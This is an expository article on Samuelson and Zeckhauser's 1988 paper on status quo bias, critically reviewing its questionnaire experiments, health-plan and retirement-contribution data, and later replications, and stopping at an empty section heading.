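# Samuelson and Zeckhauser's "Status Quo Bias in Decision Making" (1988)

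## What the paper asked and how it defined the bias

Status quo bias is the tendency to choose the status quo option more often than its other features would explain. The economists William Samuelson of Boston University and Richard Zeckhauser of Harvard named the bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the opening article in the first issue of the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*.

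Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked whether people are more likely to choose an option merely because it is the status quo, which they defined as doing nothing or keeping one's current or previous choice. Nearly all real decisions include such an option, like re-electing the incumbent, buying the same brand or staying in a job, but economics textbooks treat all options alike. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied the question using a questionnaire of imagined decisions and records of real choices about health insurance and retirement savings.

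### The rational choice model

Most economists at the time would have assumed the answer was no. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, wrote that economics differs from other social sciences in the belief that stable, well-defined preferences and rational choices can explain most behavior. In the model behind that belief, when outcomes are certain, a person ranks the options and chooses the top one. The ranking is transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An observer who knows the ranking can always predict the choice, and adding or removing an option that is not at the top does not change it.

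When outcomes are uncertain, the person also needs probabilities. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version, the person gives each possible outcome of an option a probability *p* and a utility *u*, a number for how much the outcome is worth to them. The option's expected utility is the sum of the products, *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ and so on, and the person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

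Both calculations include only features that the person cares about, and the order of the options on the page and their labels are not among them. Calling a bond "your present investment" does not change its yield, so it should not change how anyone ranks the bond. If moving the label from one option to another changes what people choose, then either the label comes with a real advantage or disadvantage, or the model is wrong about how people choose.

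Switching often has a transition cost, which is the money, time or effort it takes. Someone who stays with a phone company that is $50 a year worse, because leaving would take $80 worth of fees and time, may be behaving as the model predicts. A fair test therefore has to use decisions in which switching takes little or no money, time or effort.

There is also a small gap in the model, which Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, pointed out. It has no prediction for a person who values two options exactly equally. Such a person has no reason to switch, just as nobody bothers to swap one dollar bill for another, and so will probably stay put without violating anything. If preferences are precise, though, this should hardly matter. A penny added to one side would break the tie, and exact ties between two different things must be rare. They could not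 move the choices of a whole group very far. (Gal himself doubts that preferences are precise.)

### Neutral and status quo versions

To test whether labeling an option as the status quo affects choices, a researcher needs to pose the same decision with and without the label. Suppose an employee must choose between two health plans, A and B. In a neutral version, the employee has just joined the firm, so neither plan is the status quo. In a status quo version, the plans and prices are the same, but the employee already has plan A. Samuelson and Zeckhauser called plan B an alternative to the status quo, meaning an option that would require a change. In a third version, the employee already has plan B, and plan A is the alternative.

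Plan A thus appears in three positions, and the researcher can count how often people choose it in each. Under the rational choice model the three rates should be equal, apart from chance. Status quo bias predicts an order instead:

rate as the status quo > rate in the neutral version > rate as an alternative to the status quo

If 80 percent of people keep plan A, that may only mean that A is the better plan. The neutral version provides a baseline by showing how popular A is when nobody has it yet.

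Under this definition, the bias is a property of groups. Each participant in the 1988 experiments saw only one version of a question, so the experiments could not show that any one person was inconsistent. The participants seem to have noticed this, since in the discussions afterward most accepted the overall pattern but were a little skeptical that they would fall for it themselves.

Some later definitions don't fit the paper. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), who replicated four of the original questions in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, describe the bias as a preference for continuing with "a previously chosen option." That is too narrow, because in many of the 1988 questions the person in the story never chose the status quo, which came with an inheritance or a new job. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied both a status quo imposed by the wording and one the participant had picked earlier,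 and it is an open question whether the bias works the same way in both cases.

### Why staying put does not prove a bias

One of the paper's opening stories is about a small German town. The West German government wanted to strip-mine the lignite (brown coal) under it, and the law required the government to move the town. It offered to rebuild the town in a similar valley nearby, at its own expense, and its specialists suggested scores of layouts. The townspeople picked one that closely resembled the old town, whose winding streets had developed over centuries without a plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser took the story from a 1983 book by O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson on public opposition to the siting of facilities.

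Samuelson and Zeckhauser reasoned that the town's old layout was probably inefficient for modern life, and that the residents might have kept any layout with centuries of history. If so, the choice would violate the rational choice model. Xiao and colleagues retell the story less cautiously, suggesting that people who were maximizing utility would have been happy with a modern plan.

But the residents may have liked their town's layout. A person can value a street plan for keeping the same neighbors and a familiar way to the baker as reasonably as for its wide roads. Separating a liking for the layout from status quo bias would have required offering the same plans to people who were going to live in the new valley but had never lived in the old town, and nobody did that. The example is also a single town, reported because its choice was odd. And it fits the paper's own definition badly,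 since the old town was about to become a mine and no one could keep it. The copy was a new option like the others and took as much work to build.

Even with far better data, persistence, which means making the same choice again, may or may not reflect a bias. For example, an invented firm has 1,000 long-serving employees, 600 in health plan A and 400 in plan B. This year 20 people switch from A to B and 10 switch from B to A. Only 3 percent of employees have switched, and plan A now has 590 members, or 59 percent.

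We can test whether this strong persistence reflects a bias by comparing the old staff with the 200 people who joined the firm this year and had no plan to keep. If 118 of the newcomers (59 percent) pick plan A, the same share as among the old staff, there is no sign of a bias, because the old staff hold the plans that people choose when they start afresh. But plan B may have become cheaper since the old staff enrolled, so that only 60 newcomers (30 percent) pick A. If the old staff chose as these newcomers do, about 300 of them would be in plan A, but 590 are. A status quo bias would produce this surplus of 290 people, provided that the two groups are alike in age, health and whatever else affects the choice, and that switching takes the old staff little effort or money.

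In the first case, however, employees who never reconsidered their plan would produce the same figures, because their old choices would happen to match what newcomers want today. The comparison can reveal a bias only when newcomers' choices have shifted over time. Samuelson and Zeckhauser stated this condition, and they also warned, about one of their experiments, that a high rate of repeated choices is not in itself evidence of bias.

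### What was known before 1988

A switching rate of 3 percent is realistic. In "Persistence in the Choice of Health Plans" (1985), Neipp and Zeckhauser found that about 3 percent of employees at Harvard and at the Polaroid Corporation changed health plans each year. The rate showed that most employees kept their plans but not why, so the finding still had at least two possible explanations when Zeckhauser came to write the 1988 paper.

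Thaler had come closer to describing a bias in 1980, when he coined the term endowment effect for the way people ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate it with an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and, when the price reached $200, would neither sell a bottle nor buy another. They also describe an experiment that Knetsch and Sinden published in 1984. Some participants received a lottery ticket and others received $2, and very few traded when later given the chance to swap theirs for the other item. In the terms used above, the experiment had two status quo versions, with real goods, and no neutral version.

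Samuelson and Zeckhauser credited Thaler as the first researcher to discuss status quo bias, but the bias is distinct from Thaler's endowment effect. The endowment effect concerns things that people own, and researchers usually measure it in prices. Status quo bias shows up in how often people choose an option, which can be something nobody owns, such as a way of dividing a public budget.

Thaler's explanation drew on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of equal size, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had introduced in 1979. According to Gal, they needed it to explain why people want a premium before they will accept a bet they are equally likely to win or lose. Loss aversion applies to the status quo if people measure every change from their current position. A switch that saves $100 on one bill and adds $100 to another leaves a person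 no worse off, but it feels like a loss of $100 if losses count double, roughly the ratio Kahneman and colleagues report for modest sums.

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman had also described anchoring, in which people start from a given value and adjust too little. When people decide on an amount, they can easily start from last year's figure.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also drew on Kahneman and Tversky's 1982 work on regret. They illustrated it with two neighbors whose shares in Company A fell from $1,000 to $700. One had held the shares all along, and the other had switched to them from Company B. Kahneman and Tversky found that people expect the one who switched to feel more regret, though both lost the same amount. A person who foresees that regret has a motive to stay with the status quo.

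So researchers had suggested several possible causes of the effect before it had a name. Xiao and colleagues credit the 1988 paper with the first demonstration of the bias in controlled experiments.

### Defaults and omissions

Doing nothing is usually the same as keeping what one has, but not always. The work on regret raises this difficulty, which the 1988 definition does not address.

A default is the option a person receives if he or she makes no choice. For example, New Jersey and Pennsylvania set opposite defaults for car insurance. New Jersey gave drivers a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue unless they paid extra for the full right, while Pennsylvania gave them the full right unless they asked for the cheaper policy. Xiao and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Johnson and others in which 75 percent of Pennsylvanians kept the full right to sue and 20 percent of people in New Jersey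 chose to buy it. A driver buying a first policy faces a default but has no earlier choice to keep. Conversely, if an employer cancels every health plan on December 31 unless the employee signs up again, last year's plan is the status quo but no longer the default.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's definition includes "doing nothing," so it counts defaults as part of the status quo. Their questionnaire, however, had no defaults. Participants had to mark an answer even to keep the old option, which took as much effort as choosing a new one. The experiments' results therefore can't be explained by people failing to fill in a form.

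In the imagined stories, though, keeping the status quo still meant not acting, and people may favor inaction for its own sake, which is called omission bias. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, define it more strictly, as a preference for harm caused by omissions over equal or lesser harm caused by acts. In an earlier experiment, they asked participants to imagine that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and to say how much risk from a vaccine they would accept to prevent it. Most answered well below 9 in 10,000, and the reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average. Neither option would preserve the present state, in which every child is alive and well, so a wish to preserve it cannot easily explain the answers. Researchers dispute how general the bias is, and some have reported a bias toward action instead.

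Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated status quo bias from omission bias, the preference for inaction. When participants were told that keeping the status quo required action and that inaction would bring change, they favored the change. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo. When both options led to something new, they still leaned toward the one that required no action. Ritov and Baron concluded that what people called status quo bias was largely omission bias.

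Later experiments showed that this conclusion went too far. Schweitzer (1994) also found omission bias when no option preserved the status quo, but unlike Ritov and Baron, he found a status quo bias when every option required action. In new experiments reported in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994), Baron and Ritov then found a bias toward the status quo that was independent of any preference for inaction. They accepted that the usual measure combines this bias with a preference for inaction. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions use that measure, so some of the extra choices that an option gained as the status quo may have come from a dislike of acting, and the 1988 design gives no way to tell how many.

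## The inheritance question and the other imagined choices

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave their questionnaire to 486 students in economics classes at Boston University's School of Management and Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. More than three-quarters were first-year MBA students. The others were final-year business undergraduates or students of public policy and public administration. The students answered in class, without pay, in 20 to 25 minutes, and over 96 percent completed every question.

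### How the questionnaire worked

Part One had eight questions. The first six, which supply the paper's main evidence, asked students to pick one option from a short list. (The last two asked for a division of water and a change in office rent, and Part Two asked for two airline decisions in a row.)

Each of the six questions came in 15 versions. Five versions offered four options, with one version neutral and one presenting each option as the status quo. Four versions offered three options and followed the same pattern. The other six offered two options, for which Samuelson and Zeckhauser chose two pairs and wrote a neutral version and two status quo versions for each pair. Each student saw only one version of a question, so nobody could notice the change of label and try to answer consistently. But with 486 students and 15 versions, each version had an average of only 32 students, and some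 had fewer than 20.

The status quo versions always listed the status quo first, so that students would not be confused about which option it was. A preference for whatever is at the top of a list would therefore look like status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser varied the order of the options in the neutral versions and of the alternatives in the status quo versions, and found that order made no difference. Neither check fully rules out the problem, because the neutral versions showed the options in a two-by-two grid, and the alternatives in the status quo versions never took the top line. Better evidence came in 2021, when Xiao and colleagues shuffled all the options and still found the bias in three of the four questions they repeated.

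The answers had no consequences for the participants, and a skeptic could say that people with their own money at stake would take the trouble to choose rationally. Samuelson and Zeckhauser replied that people correct an arithmetic error once someone points it out, but have no obvious way to avoid status quo bias beyond trying to weigh the options evenly. They also argued that real life offers more reasons to keep the status quo than a questionnaire does. A person may have lived with a choice for years, defended it to colleagues, or never noticed that there was anything to decide, whereas the questionnaire always spelled out the alternatives.

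The second reply is the better one, but it predicts more persistence outside the classroom, and some of that persistence would have good reasons, such as convenience, and would not be a bias. High stakes could also make people think harder. Samuelson and Zeckhauser admitted that they had no definitive answer to the charge that their questions were unrepresentative, and pointed instead to their records of real choices.

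### The inheritance question

In the neutral version of the second question, the paper's best known, the student imagines being a serious reader of the financial pages who has had little to invest until now and has just inherited a large sum from a great-uncle. In one status quo version, the great-uncle leaves a portfolio of cash and securities, with a significant portion in a moderate-risk stock, Company A. The student can leave the portfolio intact or move into something else, and the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. Three more status quo versions each put the inheritance into one of the other investments.

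Some people who heard the paper at seminars suspected that students were imagining transition costs anyway. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore gave some students a new wording, in which the bank handling the inheritance could buy and sell at negligible cost. They did the same for two other questions in Part One. The answers did not differ significantly from those to the original wording, so the published figures combine both sets of answers.

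All versions gave the odds for each investment but left the expected returns for the student to work out:

- The moderate-risk stock had a 50 percent chance of rising 30 percent, a 20 percent chance of staying level and a 30 percent chance of falling 20 percent. Its expected return is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 9 percent.
- The high-risk stock had a 40 percent chance of doubling, a 30 percent chance of staying level and a 30 percent chance of falling 40 percent, for an expected return of 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 28 percent.
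- Treasury bills returned a nearly certain 9 percent.
- Municipal bonds returned 6 percent free of tax, which beats a taxable 9 percent for anyone who pays more than a third in tax.

No single choice is right for everyone, since a cautious person can reasonably turn down the high-risk stock's 28 percent expected return. The moderate-risk stock has the same expected return as Treasury bills but a good chance of a loss, yet nearly twice as many students chose it over the other options as chose Treasury bills in the neutral version. The table gives the results with four options. The last column is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the share of students who chose an investment when it was the status quo and the share who chose it when it was an alternative.

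| Investment | As the status quo | Neutral version | As an alternative | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk stock | 39% (7 of 18) | 32% (9 of 28) | 29% (27 of 93) | 0.40 |
| High-risk stock | 28% (8 of 29) | 18% (5 of 28) | 21% (17 of 82) | 0.50 |
| Treasury bills | 29% (13 of 45) | 18% (5 of 28) | 17% (11 of 66) | 0.15 |
| Municipal bonds | 47% (9 of 19) | 32% (9 of 28) | 21% (19 of 92) | 0.02 |

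A larger share of students chose each investment when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative, but only the gap for municipal bonds is clearly significant. Seven students chose the moderate-risk stock when it was the status quo, which gave it a 39 percent share. If two of them had chosen differently, its share would have been 28 percent, slightly below its share as an alternative.

The results were no more consistent when students had fewer options. With three options, 38 percent chose the moderate-risk stock when it was the status quo and 44 percent when it was an alternative, the opposite of status quo bias. The high-risk stock had shown little effect among four options, but among three, 50 percent chose it as the status quo and 21 percent as an alternative, a gap that chance would produce about one time in a hundred. When students chose between just these two stocks, each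 was 19 percentage points more popular as the status quo, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level.

The wording is also flawed. A student who keeps the great-uncle's portfolio keeps some cash and other securities along with Company A, while the neutral version offers Company A alone. The status quo option is therefore a little safer than the neutral one, which may appeal to cautious students. On its own, the inheritance question is weak evidence for the bias.

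### Questions 1 to 6 together

The case for the bias is much stronger across all six questions. In Question 1, students chose among four ways for a highway safety commission to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. In the neutral version, 18 percent chose to spend 70 percent on cars and 30 percent on roads. When that was the commission's current split, 52 percent chose it.

In Question 4, students choose among teaching jobs that differ in location, prestige, salary and the chance of tenure. In one of the two-option forms, 26 percent of students preferred a West Coast job to an East Coast job when both were new offers. When the West Coast job was described as the student's current job, 79 percent chose to keep it.

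In Question 3, the student bids to supply mattresses to the US armed forces, which would cost the firm $100,000. A bid of $115,000 has a 70 percent chance of winning, for an expected profit of $10,500. A bid of $125,000 has a 50 percent chance, for an expected profit of $12,500. Students chose the $115,000 bid most often in every condition, but its share rose from 45 percent when another bid matched the firm's usual markup to 58 percent in the neutral version and 76 percent when the $115,000 bid matched the usual markup.

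The other two questions gave mixed results. Question 5 is about adding prison places, and the plan for a 2,000-place prison in a densely settled area gained almost nothing from being the status quo. Question 6 is about the color of a new Volvo station wagon. All the colors gained significantly from being the status quo when four were on offer, but none did when there were only two or three. In the four-color version, 53 percent chose red when it was the status quo, compared with 15 percent when it was an alternative.

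Across all versions of the six questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser could compare an option's three shares in 66 cases. The predicted order (highest as the status quo, lowest as an alternative) held in 46 of them. Three shares can fall in six orders, so chance alone would have produced the predicted order in about 11 cases.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also tested the gap between the status quo share and the alternative share. This gives only 54 tests, because in a two-option question one option's gain is the other's loss, so a single test covers both. The gap was significant at the 10 percent level in 31 tests, compared with about five expected by chance, and it ran in the predicted direction in 50. The tests are not independent, since the same students answered all six questions, but the pattern is so lopsided that this hardly matters.

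### The fitted equations and the election example

To estimate the size of the bias, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted straight lines to the 66 cases, using an option's neutral share to predict its share in the other two positions:

share as the status quo = 0.177 + 0.83 × neutral share

share as an alternative = 0.83 × neutral share

The slopes have to match because the shares in each version must add up to 100 percent. If two options have neutral shares of 70 and 30 percent and the first becomes the status quo, the equations predict a share of 0.177 + 0.581, or about 76 percent, for the first and 25 percent for the second. The total is 101 because of rounding and a tiny constant that the second equation leaves out.

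The equations describe what would happen if about 17 percent of people chose the status quo option, whatever it was, and everyone else chose as in the neutral version. They would fit equally well if everyone leaned slightly toward the status quo, so the experiment cannot show which of these happened.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated the result with an election, which they called a metaphor and not an explanation of real elections. Suppose two candidates would each win 50 percent if neither held the office. If one of them is the incumbent, that candidate would get 0.177 + 0.83 × 0.50 = 0.592 by their equations, and would win by 59 percent to 41. If four candidates would each win 25 percent without an incumbent, an incumbent among them would get 0.177 + 0.83 × 0.25 = 38.5 percent, and each challenger would get 20.5 percent. In a two-way race, an incumbent could narrowly win even if the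 same candidate would get only 39 percent when neither held the office.

The incumbent gains 9 points in the first race and 13.5 in the second. In the equations, the status quo's gain over its neutral share is 0.177 − 0.17 × neutral share, so it is larger for unpopular options. The number of options had no significant effect of its own. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser let the equations differ for two, three and four options, none of the differences came close to significance. A candidate with a neutral share of 25 percent would gain the same 13.5 points against one opponent as against three. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concluded that the relative bias grows with the number of options, and Xiao and colleagues repeat the claim, but more options usually mean a larger gain only because they split the neutral vote into smaller shares.

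Samuelson and Zeckhauser called these regressions "rough-and-ready." They pooled all the questions without allowing for differences between them, and a straight line can in principle predict shares below 0 or above 100 percent. A further problem, which they did not mention, is that each neutral share comes from just 17 to 46 students, and random error in the predictor flattens a fitted line. The true slope may therefore be closer to 1 than to 0.83, in which case unpopular options would gain no more than popular ones with the same number of competitors. The more reliable result is the average gap of about 18 points between an option's share as the status quo and its share as an alternative, which does not depend on the slope.

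### Later tests of the same questions

Xiao and colleagues found no earlier preregistered replication of the questionnaire, although the paper had thousands of citations by then. (In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.) They also calculated the original study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For the 16 options they planned to retest, its average power to detect effects as large as those reported in 1988 was 0.57. They cautioned that power calculated after the fact is unreliable, but low power helps explain why results for the same investment varied so much from one version to the next.

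They recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A first sample of 311 answered the budget and car color questions. A year later, a second sample of 316 answered those and the inheritance and job questions. They used only the four-option versions, with about 60 people in each. Before seeing the options, participants had to correctly answer questions about the story, including what the status quo was. This ruled out careless reading but also drew attention to the status quo label, which many of the 1988 students had not consciously noticed.

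The budget question gave the strongest results in both samples, and participants chose every split significantly more often as the status quo than as an alternative. The job question also supported the bias, but the car color question gave little or no support. In the first sample, participants chose no color significantly more often as the status quo than as an alternative. In the second, they chose red and tan significantly more often as the status quo, but silver blue slightly less often. The 1988 students had also shown no significant effect for color when they had only two or three to choose from, so the new color results differ less from the 1988 results than they seem to.

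For the inheritance question, all four investments followed the predicted order, but the effects were modest. Xiao and colleagues measured them with Cohen's *h*, a scale for the gap between two percentages on which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gaps between status quo and alternative ranged from 0.16 to 0.47, and those between status quo and neutral from 0.09 to 0.31. For comparison, the 1988 gap of 47 to 21 percent for municipal bonds comes to a little under 0.6. Neither of the two stocks showed a significant difference in either comparison. Xiao and colleagues counted the question as a success because its results were consistent with the original ones, but the original evidence was weak and the new evidence is still fairly weak.

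The replication did not include the mattress or prison questions, and it could not test whether the number of options matters. It also did not separate the status quo from the default. Yam and Feldman designed a study to separate them, and Chambers (2023) accepted it in principle in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, before they had collected any data. Their plan repeats a 2011 light bulb experiment by Dinner and others and does not use the 1988 questions. It varies which bulbs are already in the fixtures separately from which bulbs are the default, with a neutral version of each.

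Two recent studies used a chatbot to ask people the budget, inheritance and job questions, with two options each. Pilli and Nallur (2025) recruited 756 people for *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* and found a significant bias only in the budget question. For *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), they analyzed answers from 1,100 people and found a significant bias in the budget and job questions but an effect close to zero in the inheritance question. The two studies share a preregistration, so their samples probably overlap. In the 2026 study, they also asked language models to predict the participants' choices. With minimal instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced the human pattern across the three questions, though it greatly exaggerated the bias in the job question.

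## Repeated choices: airline leases, health plans and retirement contributions

In the questions about budgets, jobs and cars, the wording set the status quo. Outside a questionnaire, the status quo is often a person's own earlier choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied three cases of earlier choices: students' two answers to a question about an airline, the health plans of Harvard employees, and the pension contributions of college teachers across the United States.

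### The airline question

The last part of the questionnaire placed the student on the management team of a small airline based in Chicago. The team had to lease aircraft a year in advance, based only on a forecast. In the bad forecast, the economy would grow by 1.5 percent and price wars had pushed fares down. In the good forecast, it would grow by 4.5 percent and fares were steady. After choosing a fleet, the student handed in the sheet and received another for the following year, which restated the first choice and gave the opposite forecast.

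Repeating a choice is not in itself a sign of bias, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave some students the good forecast first and others the bad one, then compared students who had the same forecast in different years. Students who got the bad forecast in year one had no earlier choice to stick to, while most of those who got it in year two had just leased a large fleet because their first forecast was good. If students tend to stick with a choice because they already made it, those who got the bad forecast second should have leased large fleets under that forecast more often than those who got it first.

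Each of 319 students answered one of four versions of the question, which differed in the fleets on offer. The table shows how many chose a large fleet, meaning nine or ten aircraft instead of four to six. Status quo bias predicts a lower share in year two under a good forecast and a higher share in year two under a bad one.

| Version | Good forecast, year one | Good forecast, year two | Bad forecast, year one | Bad forecast, year two |
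|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (51 students) | 64% | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 2 (95 students) | 74% | 37% | 34% | 49% |
| 3 (48 students) | 58% | 69% | 66% | 58% |
| 4 (125 students) | 87% | 66% | 62% | 79% |

Version 4 gave the clearest result, with both gaps significant at the 5 percent level. Many students adjusted little or not at all. Among those who had the good forecast first, 44 percent leased ten aircraft in both years, and another 32 percent went from ten to nine when the outlook turned bad.

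In version 1, about four in five students repeated their choice, but the relevant gaps were small enough to be due to chance. In version 2, the gap was very large under the good forecast. Under the bad forecast, the probability of a chance result was 0.15, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser called significant even though they had used a threshold of 0.10 for the earlier questions.

In version 3, both gaps ran opposite to the prediction, though neither was significant. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attributed this to an option to lease a large fleet and advertise more, which students liked even better in bad times than in good. Their explanation is reasonable, because the test works only if the first forecast changes the first choice in the expected direction. In version 3, students who started with the bad forecast leased slightly more large fleets than those who started with the good one, so they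 had more to keep in year two.

The last three versions are also harder to interpret because students chose between two options in year one and among four in year two, and a longer list can change people's choices even without a status quo. Comparing students within year two of version 4 is safer because they all had the same four options. In that year, 79 percent of those given a bad forecast leased a large fleet, compared with 66 percent of those given a good one. The previous year's forecast seems to have mattered more than the current one, although a gap of this size between groups of 75 and 50 students could be due to chance.

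Samuelson and Zeckhauser noted that students might have had a sensible reason for this behavior, since someone who has just been through a bad year may distrust a good forecast and lease fewer aircraft. To discourage such distrust, they told students on the second sheet that the earlier forecasts appeared to be about on target, but added that it was "still too early to tell." The standard wording also mentioned that the airline had made a modest profit, which is a reason to keep the existing fleet. Some students got a version that left out the profit and said that changing the lease cost nothing, and their answers did not differ significantly from the others. The profit therefore probably did not cause the behavior, but distrust of the forecasts might have.

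Samuelson and Zeckhauser claimed only "some evidence" of bias from the airline question, mainly when there were many options. Even that evidence depends heavily on version 4, which they designed after versions 2 and 3 gave conflicting results.

### Health plans at Harvard

In 1986, 9,185 Harvard employees belonged to one of eight health plans. Two were Blue Cross/Blue Shield plans, which let patients choose their doctors. The other six were health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which generally charge less but limit patients to doctors in the HMO's network. Only four of the eight plans existed at Harvard in 1980, when 62 percent of members were in the standard Blue Cross plan. By 1986 that plan's share had fallen to 30 percent.

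Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that newcomers accounted for most of the HMOs' growth. Few employees changed plans in any one year, although at first sight they seemed to have left the old plan as better ones became available. Because newcomers' choices had shifted toward HMOs, comparing them with the choices of longer-standing members could reveal a bias.

New enrollees were younger than old ones, and younger people liked Blue Cross less, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared people of similar ages. They counted employees as new if they first chose a plan in 1985 or 1986, and as old if they first chose one before 1980. Hardly anyone aged 21 to 31 had been at Harvard that long, so for them "old" meant 1982 or earlier. The table shows the share of each group in the standard Blue Cross plan.

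| Age | New enrollees | Old enrollees |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Existing enrollees were two to four times as likely as new enrollees of the same age to have Blue Cross, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser then asked how much switching would remove the difference. In 1985–86, 3.8 percent of members switched plans, and 3.6 percent did in 1986–87. The 1986–87 transfers lowered Blue Cross's share of members who had enrolled before 1986 from 31.0 to 29.2 percent. Only 9.8 percent of employees who first enrolled in 1986 had chosen Blue Cross. Ten times as many transfers would have brought the earlier members' choices as close as possible to the new members', with 13.2 percent in Blue Cross. The multiple varied by age, from 2 for the youngest group to 13 for people aged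 42 to 51.

The tenfold figure describes a single year, and even a low rate of switching accumulates over several years. Employees who had enrolled before 1980 belonged to a membership that was 62 percent Blue Cross. By 1986, Blue Cross covered between 33 and 50 percent of those still at Harvard in each of the three older age groups. Retirements probably explain some of the fall, since Blue Cross was most popular with the oldest employees, but many long-serving employees must also have left the plan.

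The low transfer rate also had an exception in 1985, when Harvard introduced a cheaper Blue Cross plan with higher deductibles, the amounts patients pay before the insurance contributes. That year 8.1 percent of members changed plans, and well over half of them moved from the standard Blue Cross plan to the cheaper one. New and existing enrollees ended up in the cheaper plan at almost the same rate.

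Samuelson and Zeckhauser attributed this mainly to familiarity. A Blue Cross member could more easily make a small change within a known plan than study several HMOs. But they also pointed out that the cheaper plan kept the free choice of doctor. An employee who moved to it could keep the same doctor, while one who moved to an HMO might have to find a new one. For a patient with a long illness and a trusted specialist, that is a serious transition cost. A wish to keep their doctors could also explain why old enrollees moved readily between the Blue Cross plans but rarely to an HMO. Many newcomers may have lacked this reason to avoid HMOs because they had no local doctor yet.

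Samuelson and Zeckhauser controlled only for age when they compared existing and new enrollees. The groups may also have differed in health, family size, income or type of job, and people who stay at one employer for many years may be more cautious than those who have just arrived. Transfers between plans also suggest that the groups had different tastes. Nearly half of the 1986 newcomers chose the Harvard University Group Health Plan, an HMO, but that plan gained only 10 members from transfers in 1986–87. Bay State, an HMO that Harvard had added in 1984, gained 34, although under 4 percent of the newcomers chose it. People who switched had overcome any inertia, so they should have gone to the same plans as newcomers if they wanted the same things. The numbers are small and show only net gains, but they suggest that newcomers were an imperfect guide to what existing members would have chosen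 if they were choosing for the first time.

The Harvard data show a large difference between people with and without a previous choice, as the definition of status quo bias requires. The data don't show how much of that difference was bias, but some of it probably was, since it is hard to believe that every older employee who kept their plan had a doctor worth the extra premium.

### Retirement contributions at TIAA-CREF

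College teachers in the United States commonly save for retirement through TIAA-CREF. In 1986 it had about 850,000 participants, who divided their contributions between TIAA, a fund of bonds, loans, mortgages and real estate, and CREF, a stock fund. They could change how they divided future contributions once a year, free of charge and, unlike people switching health plans, without the risk of losing a doctor.

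In a 1986 TIAA survey, only 28 percent of participants had ever changed how they divided their contributions, 20 percent once and 8 percent more than once. Samuelson and Zeckhauser divided 28 percent by the average membership of 12 years and concluded that fewer than 2.5 percent made a change in any given year. This calculation counts people who changed several times as if they had changed once. Allowing two changes for each of them raises the rate to 3 percent a year, which is still very low.

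Between 1981 and 1986, the returns on the two funds varied widely, but the overall pattern of contributions hardly changed. Each year, about 46 or 47 percent of participants split their money equally between the funds, and 22 to 24 percent put everything into TIAA.

New participants, however, chose much as old ones did. Among people in their thirties, 49 percent of new participants and 48 percent of old ones split their contributions equally. Among people in their forties, the figures were 50 and 49 percent. With so many participants, even a one-point gap is statistically significant. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore asked whether the gaps were large enough to matter, and found that most were not.

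The gaps were largest among older people. Of those aged 60 and over, 38 percent of new participants and 33 percent of existing ones put everything into TIAA. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested that new participants near retirement picked the safer fund, while existing participants kept a riskier plan from their youth. This is possible, but the gap is only 5 points, and people who start a pension at 60 may differ in many ways from colleagues with decades of savings. Among people under 30, existing participants were more cautious, with 27 percent entirely in TIAA compared with 23 percent of new participants.

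Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that this comparison could not establish whether participants were biased toward the status quo, because newcomers' choices had not changed much over time. They looked for other signs of bias in the TIAA survey. Almost all participants knew that they could change their choice for free. Only one in three felt that their original choice had been informed, and one in four called it a guess. Those who had changed usually had a reason, most often the performance of the stock market, but very few of the others had a particular reason for staying.

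These answers make it unlikely that most participants were carefully confirming a good decision each year. But they do not show that participants would have chosen differently without a status quo, because someone who guessed an equal split at 30 might well guess the same split again at 45.

The abstract of the 1988 paper nevertheless cites the health plan and retirement data as showing that the bias is "substantial in important real decisions." The Harvard data give this claim some support, subject to the reservations above. The TIAA-CREF data show strong persistence but provide very little direct evidence of bias, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser discuss them more cautiously in the body of the paper than in the abstract.

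Later records from the same pension system confirm this persistence. In *How Do Household Portfolio Shares Vary With Age?* (2004), Ameriks and Zeldes examined the quarterly accounts of about 16,000 randomly selected participants, almost half of whom made no active change to their allocation in nine years. More participants made a change than the 1986 survey would suggest, though the two sources may not count the same kinds of change.

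Financial advisers often recommend moving gradually out of stocks with age. One rule of thumb sets the percentage in stocks at 100 minus a person's age. Ameriks and Zeldes found no evidence that people made this gradual shift, although some older participants left the stock market altogether around the time they began to draw on their savings. Keeping the same allocation can be the right choice, however. Economists showed in the late 1960s that the best share to hold in stocks is the same at every age under certain assumptions about returns, income and attitudes to risk.

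### Later evidence from electricity and health insurance

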